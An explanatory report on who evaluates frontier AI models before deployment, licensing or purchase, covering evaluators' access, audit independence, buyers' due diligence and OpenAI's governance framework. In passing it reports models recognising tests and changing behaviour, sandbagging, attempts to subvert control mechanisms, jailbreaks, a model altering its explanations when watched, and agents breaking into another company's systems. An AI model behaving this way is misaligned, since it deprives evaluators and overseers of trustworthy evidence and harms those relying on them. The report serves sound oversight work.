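# Who should evaluate an AI model before it is deployed, licensed or bought

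## What is tested, when, and on whose behalf

Evaluating an AI model means measuring what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Companies and governments do this before a model is released, licensed or bought, and often again afterwards. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best current models across a wide range of general benchmarks.

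The developer is the company that trains a model and holds its weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model responds. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, whether it built, licensed or bought it. One company is often both. Before a model is put to use, the developer's own staff, an internal auditor, a prospective buyer, an outside research group and a government institute may each evaluate it. These evaluators answer to different people, and most of them see only part of what the developer's staff can see.

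### What an evaluation covers

Evaluators usually start with capabilities, especially dangerous ones such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The least resource-intensive is a set of questions, with a second model grading the answers against a rubric written by domain experts. Agent tasks give the model tools and a longer job. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, it has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, a specialist spends time trying to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

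These methods take very different amounts of time. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a post on a blog about AI companies' safety practices, puts red teaming at roughly ten hours per expert and says a specialist team may spend some 10,000 hours developing a standard suite of tests. The UK institute plans to run automated tests first, which take a few days, and to bring in experts and human studies if the results look worrying. The deepest round can take several weeks.

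A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that fails a task may pass it with better prompts, further training, or software that gives it tools. Drawing out this latent ability, which evaluators call elicitation, is a large part of their skill. The UK institute admits that it has a long way to go before it could claim to come close to measuring the most a model can do.

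Safeguards are the measures that keep users from reaching a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. An evaluator measuring capability wants a copy with few safeguards, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Safeguards themselves are tested by trying to break the version that customers will get. The American and British institutes did some of both in late 2024, when they jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The model completed 90% of cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards, and obtained answers that the model should have withheld.

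A model's behaviour is separate from its ability. A model that can switch off a monitoring tool may never try, or it may try often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on behaviour, in which researchers look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control.

Evaluators may examine the company as well as the model. They can check its security against sabotage and the theft of weights or user data. They can also check whether it follows its own safety policy, who can hold back a launch, and how it handles warnings from staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, so an evaluator who examines only the model can misjudge the overall risk. They also want auditors to look at harms that build up as people interact with AI systems, such as emotional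 dependence, which would be hard to detect in a test lasting a few days.

### Tests, audits and decisions

A test is a measurement that produces a number or an observation, such as the 36% above. It does not determine what anyone should do about the result.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic review of a company's records, activities and technology, in which a qualified party establishes whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets a standard. An audit need not include any new test of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it drew on a survey about use of the model whose sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence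 of the overall level of risk. A finding like this identifies a gap in the argument but does not establish whether the model is dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how far an audit relies on the company's word. An AAL-1 audit, which they regard as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company supplies and mainly covers a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the top level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

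A safety decision determines whether to go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that its members typically follow. Staff first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results inform that judgement, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for its own results to certify that a model is safe.

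A report that states no serious fault needs careful reading. The model may have no such fault, or it may have one where the evaluator could not look. The evaluator may also have found a fault that the developer then used a contractual right to remove from the report before publication.

### Deployment, licensing and acquisition

Evaluators inform decisions about whether to deploy, license or buy a model. In each case, it matters who holds the model's weights and the records (training logs, test results, incident reports and minutes of decision-making meetings).

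In a deployment decision, the developer holds all of these and decides whether to put its own model to use. A company deploys a model when its own engineers start working with it, as well as when it releases the model to the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use alone, so an outsider who waits for the public product will never test those. The UK institute would test at several points: during training, if a model passes the previous best; after a significant update or the addition of a new tool such as web search; and after outside advances, such as a new way around safeguards, that change what users can get from an unchanged model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

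In a licensing decision, a customer considers paying to use a model it will not own. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights, and the customer sends inputs and receives outputs through an application programming interface (API). The customer knows its own users and has records of its own use, but the developer has nearly all the other information. Other licences give the customer the weights, as with open-weight models, which anyone may download. The customer can then test the model much more deeply, but still lacks the developer's training records. Brundage and colleagues observe that customers choosing a system typically combine the developer's own assessments with outside ones. The developer's assessments draw on inside access but carry a conflict of interest. Outside assessors may not have that conflict, but they may also lack the access.

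An acquirer buys the model itself or the company that made it. Until the sale closes, the seller holds the weights and records, and the buyer sees only what the seller agrees to show. Companies in many industries already let potential acquirers review sensitive files on controlled terms. Some use a clean team, a group of people who may read the confidential material but take no part in their employer's competitive decisions. When the sale closes, the buyer receives the weights and records, along with any undetected faults.

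That assumes the target company trains its own model. If its product runs on a licensed model, the weights stay with a developer that is not a party to the sale. Brundage and colleagues say an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Who evaluates, and with what access

Evaluators are usually labelled by their relation to the model. The first party is the developer, so Anthropic's staff are doing first-party, or internal, evaluation when they test a new Claude model before launch. The second party is the buyer or licensee, such as a hospital that tries a model on its own anonymised notes before signing a contract. This trial is part of due diligence, the investigation that a buyer or licensee commissions before committing. A third party is neither the developer nor the buyer, such as METR when it tests an OpenAI model.

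Internal audit belongs on the owner's side of this division. The owner has people outside the team under review check its controls and claims and report to its board. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is a third party who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

The label "third party" does not specify what an outside evaluator does. The Frontier Model Forum counts an assessment as third-party whether the outsider checks the developer's tests and reasoning, applies its own methods, or supplies expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An outsider that only supplies extra staff is close to being a contractor on the developer's team, so readers should not count its work as an independent opinion.

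Evaluators' access varies as much as their tasks do. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, for example by putting a thousand questions to a model through its API and scoring the replies. With deeper access, an evaluator might compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model from successive points in training, to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared. Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial visibility, such as seeing the model's intermediate reasoning, and "white-box" for full visibility of weights, architecture and training data. They also list useful material beyond the model itself, including logs of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff.

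A test can also mislead because of what the model or its developer does. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. For example, a model that notices that the company in a staged scenario does not exist may act more cautiously than it would with a real customer. Apollo Research says that its joint work with OpenAI has shown that such awareness affects behaviour. Sandbagging hides what a model can do, through underperformance or other concealment. A model might deliberately answer chemistry questions wrongly, or a developer might train it to fail the questions it expects a regulator to ask. The UK institute has also raised the concern that someone might in future manipulate systems to fail specific tests.

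The table below shows on whose behalf each evaluator works. The third-party row is the least settled. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Funding also varies among third parties. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that METR takes no compensation for its work with the companies, though they supply access and tokens (the units in which developers meter model use). Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, while nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

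| Evaluator | Who commissions the work | Who pays | Who sees the report | What its reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The developer's management | The developer | Management; the public may get a summary | Fix the model, add safeguards, delay or release it |
| Internal auditor | The owner | The owner | The owner's board and executives | Order changes to controls, or question management's account |
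| Buyer or licensee | The buyer or licensee | The buyer or licensee | Its management and advisers | Sign, bargain over price and terms, or walk away |
| Third-party evaluator | Usually the developer; sometimes the evaluator on its own initiative | The developer, or the evaluator from its own funds | The developer; the public, often with redactions | The developer can fix or delay; outsiders can criticise, or decline to buy, insure or invest |
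| Public body | A government | Taxpayers | The government and the developer; the public may get selected results | Ask for changes and prepare for the risk; block a release only where the law gives that power |

Outside testing of frontier models began on a small scale. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, ran informal evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, and AI Lab Watch found no sign of special access in the period that followed. By late 2024 the American institute had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model. In February and March 2026 testing widened to models used inside the companies, when Anthropic, Google, Meta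 and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture that month, and on 15 October it reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

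## How an owner's internal audit differs from a buyer's due diligence

An internal auditor and a prospective buyer might read the same red-teaming results, incident log and safety policy, but they would write different reports. The owner wants to know whether its controls work, while the buyer wants to know whether to go ahead with the purchase and on what terms.

| | Owner's internal audit | Buyer's due diligence |
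|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the evaluator | The owner's board | The buyer's management |
| Reporting line | The board, usually through its audit committee | The buyer's deal team, then its board |
| Access | In principle, all staff, records and data | Whatever the seller agrees to show |
| Time allowed | A yearly plan, with return visits | A fixed period before signing or closing |
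| What counts as success | Controls that work, or repairs to those that do not | A sound purchase at the right price, or a bad one avoided |
| Who may rely on the report | The owner's board | The buyer, and sometimes its lenders or insurers |
| What follows a bad finding | Repair and a follow-up check | Repair before closing, a lower price, an indemnity or withdrawal |

### How internal auditors gain independence inside the firm

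The executives whose work an internal auditor criticises may control the audit budget and the auditor's career. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, addresses this problem with its Three Lines Model. People in first-line roles make and deliver the product and manage its risks. People in second-line roles, such as compliance and information security, provide expertise and challenge how those risks are managed. Internal audit is the third line. It checks how well everyone else manages risk, and it reports to the board.

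At a frontier developer, the engineers who train and release a model would be in the first line, and the safety team that tests it would be in the second. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, no matter whom they report to, because their testing and advice are part of how management makes decisions. By that standard, a safety team's evaluation of a new model is not an internal audit, even if the team is blunt about the results. An internal auditor would check whether the team tested for the right things and whether anyone acted on its findings.

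A chief audit executive's independence depends largely on who can dismiss them. Under the IIA model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets with the executive without management present. Auditors also decline to vouch for any activity they recently ran. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn that auditors recruited from an AI company's own technical or safety teams may end up checking controls they helped design, unless they first serve a cooling-off period.

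The IIA replaced its paper on the Three Lines Model in July 2026. The new text keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). In its *Statements of Position* summary, the IIA stresses the need for safeguards when a chief auditor also takes on second-line duties.

All of this makes auditors independent of managers but not of owners. If the board wants a quick release, the chief auditor has no higher body inside the company to turn to.

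Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applied the internal audit model to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He starts from the problem that outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them only what they think the board wants to hear. A chief auditor can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk, for example by pointing out that the method behind it is flawed. Schuett mentions OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 after members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information, but he does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome.

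Much of the work Schuett has in mind is checking evaluations. Auditors could examine how staff decide which capabilities to test, since a company may never have looked for a dangerous one. They could sit in when researchers discuss results, because people who built a model and want to ship it may play down a worrying score. They could also check whether the company keeps to its own safety policy. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pausing if their safety measures fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to judge the measures adequate. Auditors could test that judgement by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading the documents.

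Schuett would also let auditors receive whistleblower complaints. An engineer who thinks a research lead is ignoring a dangerous result could go to someone outside the lead's control, and the sensitive details would stay within the company.

He concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them, and he wants outside auditors and red teams to complement the internal auditors. Few candidates have expertise in both auditing and AI. Audits could also delay a release by weeks or months, though he thinks the delay might benefit the developer as well as the public. Alphabet's share price, for example, fell by 9% after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

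Few developers seem to have taken up the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave one of five companies 25% for having an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and gave the other four zero. The same five scored between 10% and 75% for using external auditors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve companies zero for the involvement of internal audit. It graded safety frameworks, so a large company whose auditors check its accounts could still score zero if its framework gives them no part in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommends independent audit to Google DeepMind.

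European rules may change this. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to decide who will assess whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify whether employees or an outside firm should do the assessment.

An audit function can use outsiders and remain internal if the board commissions the work and receives the report. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists. The specialists add skill and credibility, while the most sensitive material can stay with employees. However, the specialists may see little of that material. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk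 of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind those responses.

### What a buyer wants from its investigation

Unlike the seller's employees, a buyer is about to risk its own money, which gives it a reason to be suspicious. But it also wants a low price, so it isn't neutral. Every fault helps it bargain, and its team has reason to exaggerate the cost of small ones.

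A buyer gains from finding faults that lower the price, but its advisers may have reason to play down a fault large enough to end the deal. An investment bank that collects its fee only if the deal closes earns nothing by recommending withdrawal, and executives who have spent months on the deal may not want to hear that recommendation. These pressures could lead advisers to report thoroughly on faults that lower the price and say little about any that would end the deal. An owner's internal auditors gain nothing from a lower valuation and have to keep working with the people they criticise, so they have more reason to soften a finding than to exaggerate it.

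Buyers also work with less information. In guidance for companies acquiring AI businesses, the law firm Reed Smith warns that both a buyer's own inquiries and outside assessments can miss skilful deception, and it advises buyers to negotiate a right to test the system before closing. An internal auditor should not have to negotiate for that right, although Gomez and colleagues discuss tiered access, clean rooms and time limits for developers worried about leaks from their own auditors. A licensee usually gets less access than an acquirer, because one customer among thousands has little leverage.

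Internal audit can be slower than a buyer's due diligence. Gomez and colleagues report that auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so three releases could come out between yearly audits. Even an unscheduled "rapid assurance" review takes six to eight weeks. A buyer with a closing date may therefore examine a new model before the owner's auditors do. But the owner's auditors can return months later to check whether management fixed the problems they found. A buyer can do this only after closing, when it owns the model and its own internal auditors do the checking.

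Internal auditors and buyers also differ in which faults they treat as serious. Suppose engineers released two updates without the safety team's required approval, and neither update did any harm. An internal auditor should take this seriously, since the same lapse could later lead to the release of a dangerous model. A buyer that plans to impose its own release process may hardly care about the missing approvals. It would be much more concerned about unlicensed training data, because it would inherit the legal claims along with the model.

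An auditor who focuses on procedure may find a company's policies in order and miss failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The company had documented risk registers and incident policies, but it had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

When internal auditors find a problem, they report it, management is supposed to repair it, and the auditors follow up. They cannot stop a release themselves because, as Mims explains, internal audit takes on no decision-making authority. A buyer that finds a problem can insist on repair before closing, pay less, obtain an indemnity (the seller's promise to cover specified losses later), or walk away. Only repair makes the model safer for anyone else. A discount compensates the buyer without fixing the fault, and a buyer that withdraws leaves the faulty model with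 the seller. A confidentiality agreement will usually prevent that buyer from telling the public or the next bidder why it left.

### Reports that a seller commissions for buyers

A seller that expects several bidders can commission one investigation from an accounting or consulting firm and offer the report to every serious bidder, instead of having each bidder send its own team. Deal lawyers call this vendor due diligence. The seller learns of problems before the bidders do and has time to fix them. For an AI company, another advantage is that one outside team handles the weights and security records instead of several.

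The seller, however, chooses the firm, agrees the scope and pays the bill. Gomez and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when audit providers also sell consultancy or software, and a firm that hopes for more work from the seller has the same conflict. Buyers therefore commonly ask for a reliance letter, in which the firm accepts legal responsibility to the buyer for its report, normally up to a fixed sum. Without the letter, a buyer harmed by a careless report may have no claim, since the firm's contract was with the seller. The letter doesn't remove the conflict, but the firm may have to pay the buyer if it favours the seller in its report. A bidder who is only allowed to read the seller's internal audit report usually has no such protection, because the auditors wrote it for the board.

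Developers that license their models could use the same device. Thousands of customers cannot each inspect the training records of a closed model, but one firm could inspect them on behalf of all. Liability would probably be the main difficulty, because a firm that accepted responsibility to every customer could face claims far larger than its fee. It would therefore want a disclaimer or a low cap on its liability. The report would also become outdated quickly, because the developer would update the model during the months the report circulated.

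### Why good sellers may fail to prove their case

A seller who knows that its model is sound would like to tell buyers so. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what can happen when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. His best-known example was the used car, whose owner has learnt its faults by driving it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument applies to AI models. Suppose that owners' valuations of their models are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each model is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every model ought to be sold, but buyers cannot tell the models apart, so all of them sell at a single price. At a price of 60, only owners who value their models at less than 60 will sell. Those models are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to buyers, so no buyer will pay 60. If the price drops to 45, owners who value their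 models at more than 45 withdraw, and the average value to a buyer falls to about 34. At any price, the average model on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so trade collapses.

Real buyers of AI know more than the buyers Akerlof described, because they can try a model and they know the developer's reputation. Akerlof also discussed guarantees and brand names as ways to counter uncertainty about quality.

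Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, gave a more hopeful argument. Suppose four sellers have models worth 100, 75, 50 and 25, and each can prove its model's worth at no cost. If all four stay silent, a buyer will offer the average, 62.5, so the owner of the best model gains by proving its worth. The remaining three models average 50, so the owner of the model worth 75 gains by disclosing too. The last two average 37.5, so the owner of the model worth 50 also discloses. The owner of the worst model gains nothing by disclosing, but the buyer can infer the model's worth from that owner's silence. Disclosure therefore doesn't have to be compulsory, provided that buyers assume a silent seller's model is the worst.

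If a developer claims that its model scores 80% on a public coding test, a customer can check by running the test. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden tendency to behave differently when it recognises a test. Reed Smith advises buyers to have the seller state in the contract that its models contain no such mechanism, but a dishonest or mistaken seller can sign that statement as well as an honest one. Passing a test is weak evidence, because a model that recognises tests might also pass. Buyers will therefore discount the claim whoever makes it, and the seller of a sound model cannot distinguish itself from other sellers.

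Buyers can infer a fault from a seller's silence only if they believe the seller knows whether the model has one. A developer that has never tested its model for sabotage can truthfully say that it has no bad results to disclose, and a developer that expects to sell may prefer not to test. Proving a result is also risky when it means showing outsiders the weights, trade secrets or working instructions for a cyberattack.

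Grossman considered warranties as well as disclosure. A promise to pay if the product fails costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one, so the buyer can treat it as evidence of quality, unlike a bare assertion. An indemnity can serve this purpose in the sale of an AI company, but only if the fault comes to light, the buyer can show that the contract covers it, and the seller can still pay. An audit that buyers trust would help more directly by giving the seller of a good product the proof it lacks.

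### The harm that neither party counts

Even if reports were accurate and sellers honest, another problem would remain, as an invented example shows. Releasing a model earns its owner 100, whether or not the model has a serious fault. A fault would cost the owner 400 in repairs and lost business, and it would cost outsiders 1,600. A buyer would gain 50 from a sound model and lose 500 on a faulty one, or only 100 with an indemnity of 400. Each party goes ahead when its expected gain is larger than its expected loss, given a chance *p* of a fault.

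| Decision | Go ahead if | Highest acceptable chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Release, counting the owner's loss | 100 > 400*p* | 25% |
| Release, counting everyone's loss | 100 > 2,000*p* | 5% |
| Purchase without an indemnity | 50(1 − *p*) > 500*p* | About 9% |
| Purchase with an indemnity of 400 | 50(1 − *p*) > 100*p* | About 33% |

Internal auditors measure a company's controls against the risk that its board has decided to accept. If the board accepts any risk below 25%, good auditors will prevent a release when the risk is 30% and management had mistakenly put it at 15%, but they will have no grounds to object to a release at 20%. The IIA lists the public among a company's possible stakeholders but leaves the board to set the appetite for risk. Some developers have tried to have wider interests represented on their boards. Schuett points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which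 can elect and remove some of the company's directors. A board that gave full weight to outsiders' losses would set the limit at 5%, and its auditors could hold management to it.

Without an indemnity, the buyer is more cautious than the owner because it could lose ten times what it could gain, but an indemnity makes it less cautious than the owner. Suppose the chance of a fault is 20%, and the seller earns 100 from the sale but must pay 400 under the indemnity if a fault appears. The seller and buyer each expect to gain 20, so both could sign even with complete information, although the expected loss to outsiders is 320.

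These figures leave out any benefit that outsiders get from the model. If its release were worth 100 to them, the limit that counts everyone would rise from 5% to 10%. The law can also narrow the gap. If courts made the owner pay for all the harm, the owner's limit would fall to 5%. The indemnities that Reed Smith recommends would cover customers' claims, product liability and regulators' penalties, so harm to outsiders does affect a negotiation when someone can demand payment for it. People who cannot sue, or cannot show which model harmed them, don't have this influence on the terms.

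Spending on tests falls short for the same reason. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10% and a perfect test is available. Without the test, the owner releases the model and expects to make 60. With it, the owner releases only a sound model and expects 90, so it would pay up to 30 for the test. When everyone's losses are counted, an untested release has an expected value of minus 100, so a test that raises this to 90 is worth 190. A buyer with no indemnity would pay up to 45 for the test, because it would not otherwise buy the model, but a buyer with an indemnity would pay no more than 10. The test is worth 160 more to everyone than to the owner because of the expected harm to outsiders, who commission neither the audit nor the due diligence.

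## The case for evaluation by the developer

A developer usually has the best chance of finding a fault in its model, though it does not bear all the harm the fault may cause. If the model is closed, only the developer can repair it. AI companies therefore want to keep the main evaluation themselves, without excluding outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety processes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise treats outside testing as an extra layer on top of the company's own. On this view, the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model, while outsiders check selected parts of that work.

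### What insiders know and can do

An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these are often hard to obtain, and that results can vary even with them because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer's staff already have all three. They can also run the test on every checkpoint and look up what changed in training between a good result and a bad one.

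Insiders also know how to get the best performance out of a model. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed the record of earlier steps and kept the relevant parts. An evaluator who left out that feature would have underestimated the model. The computing budget matters too. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one cyber evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

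But a developer can share this kind of knowledge. The UK institute ran the 100-million-token test as an outsider. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's full ability, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning.

Infrastructure is harder to share. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its staff tested whether an attacker could retrain them to give dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. They did the retraining themselves to estimate the worst case. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to do the same, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the retraining process. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

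The gpt-oss review is a good example of the division of labour that developers favour. OpenAI designed and ran the experiments, and the reviewers judged them but could not find out what a different experiment would have shown. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when someone runs the test.

The developer can also fix the problems it finds. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, described a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses a dangerous chemistry question in English but answers it in another language. The developer's staff can retrain the model or adjust a filter, then repeat the test. An outside evaluator has to report the problem, wait for a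 new version and ask for access again.

After release, the developer can see how people use the model, which matters because laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a result applies much beyond the test's specific settings. His warning applies to both internal and outside tests, but only the developer can routinely compare its test results with records of use.

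### How OpenAI takes a model from threshold to system card

OpenAI sets out its process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU code of practice. The steps are easiest to follow using the example of a hypothetical new model that is good at hacking.

OpenAI first defines the severe harm it wants to prevent, which includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company tracks four sources of such harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public resources do, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model could let a small organisation automate whole attacks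 on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Before deployment, staff run tests that serve as proxies for these abilities, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. If the imaginary model scores well below the Tier 3 level, staff may be able to rule out Tier 3. A high score does not prove that the model belongs in Tier 3, so staff look at further evidence, such as expert red teaming and sometimes an outside evaluation. OpenAI treats a measured ability as a minimum, and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

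If staff place the model in Tier 3, they add safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk, considering how severe and how likely the harm could be. If that risk is too high, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve deployment, but it must record its reasons and any foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations at this stage. The framework does not identify who gives final approval, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its separate Preparedness Framework for more detail.

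OpenAI records the results in a model report and publishes details when the model launches, usually in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

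This process has strengths. Staff cannot quietly move a threshold after seeing a bad score without departing from a published document, and an auditor can check the written reasons. But OpenAI defines the harms, sets the scores, weighs the evidence and decides how much risk to accept. It says only that it "may" consult independent evaluators. The board's safety committee oversees material changes to the framework, but OpenAI does not describe a role for it in approving each model.

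The framework also has gaps. OpenAI is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it. It also accepts that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so a developer's knowledge of its own model is not enough on that subject.

### Self-confirmation and pressure to release

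A team that designs a model's tests may repeat its own mistakes when it interprets them. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test meant to measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The questions might instead measure general knowledge of microbiology, and if the team that wrote them also interprets the scores, it may never notice. The Forum adds that outsiders who repeat a test often find coding errors, or find that small changes in wording affect the result more than the original team realised.

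Developers do publish unwelcome findings about their own models. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, misaligned behaviour on one computer-use benchmark fell from 18.8% for an earlier model to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to recognise when researchers were watching and to change its explanations. A company determined to hide bad news would have published only the benchmark result. Readers still have to trust that these were the worst problems OpenAI found.

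Commercial pressure makes that trust harder to give. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models are a little over four months ahead of open-weight competitors. A two-month delay for more tests would use up almost half of that lead. Even honest staff may stop looking for problems once they have enough evidence to justify the planned release date. Companies sometimes accept a delay, as when OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but outsiders cannot tell how often they put the schedule first.

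The same pressure may lead even sincere developers to recommend the rules that burden them least. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", though he saw a conflict of interest.

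### Secrets and secure access

An evaluator with deep access could copy a model's weights or learn how the developer trained it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these dangers for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere.

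Giving outside evaluators access to a model could create security risks. An attacker might steal the model, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Someone with access might tamper with the model or get round its safeguards. Criminals might steal an evaluator's login details. Sensitive files might leak by accident, or an evaluator's access might stay open after the work ends.

In the closest real case, Meta gave approved outside researchers full access to its LLaMA model, including the weights, in February 2023. The full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can reasonably conclude that it should not send weights to outsiders.

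Other cases in the report give less support for keeping evaluators out. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied the abilities of OpenAI's models by sending them many queries, which requires only ordinary customer access. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its models. Hurel and colleagues accept that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. They recommend matching protections to each type of evaluation and reject a blanket restriction on access.

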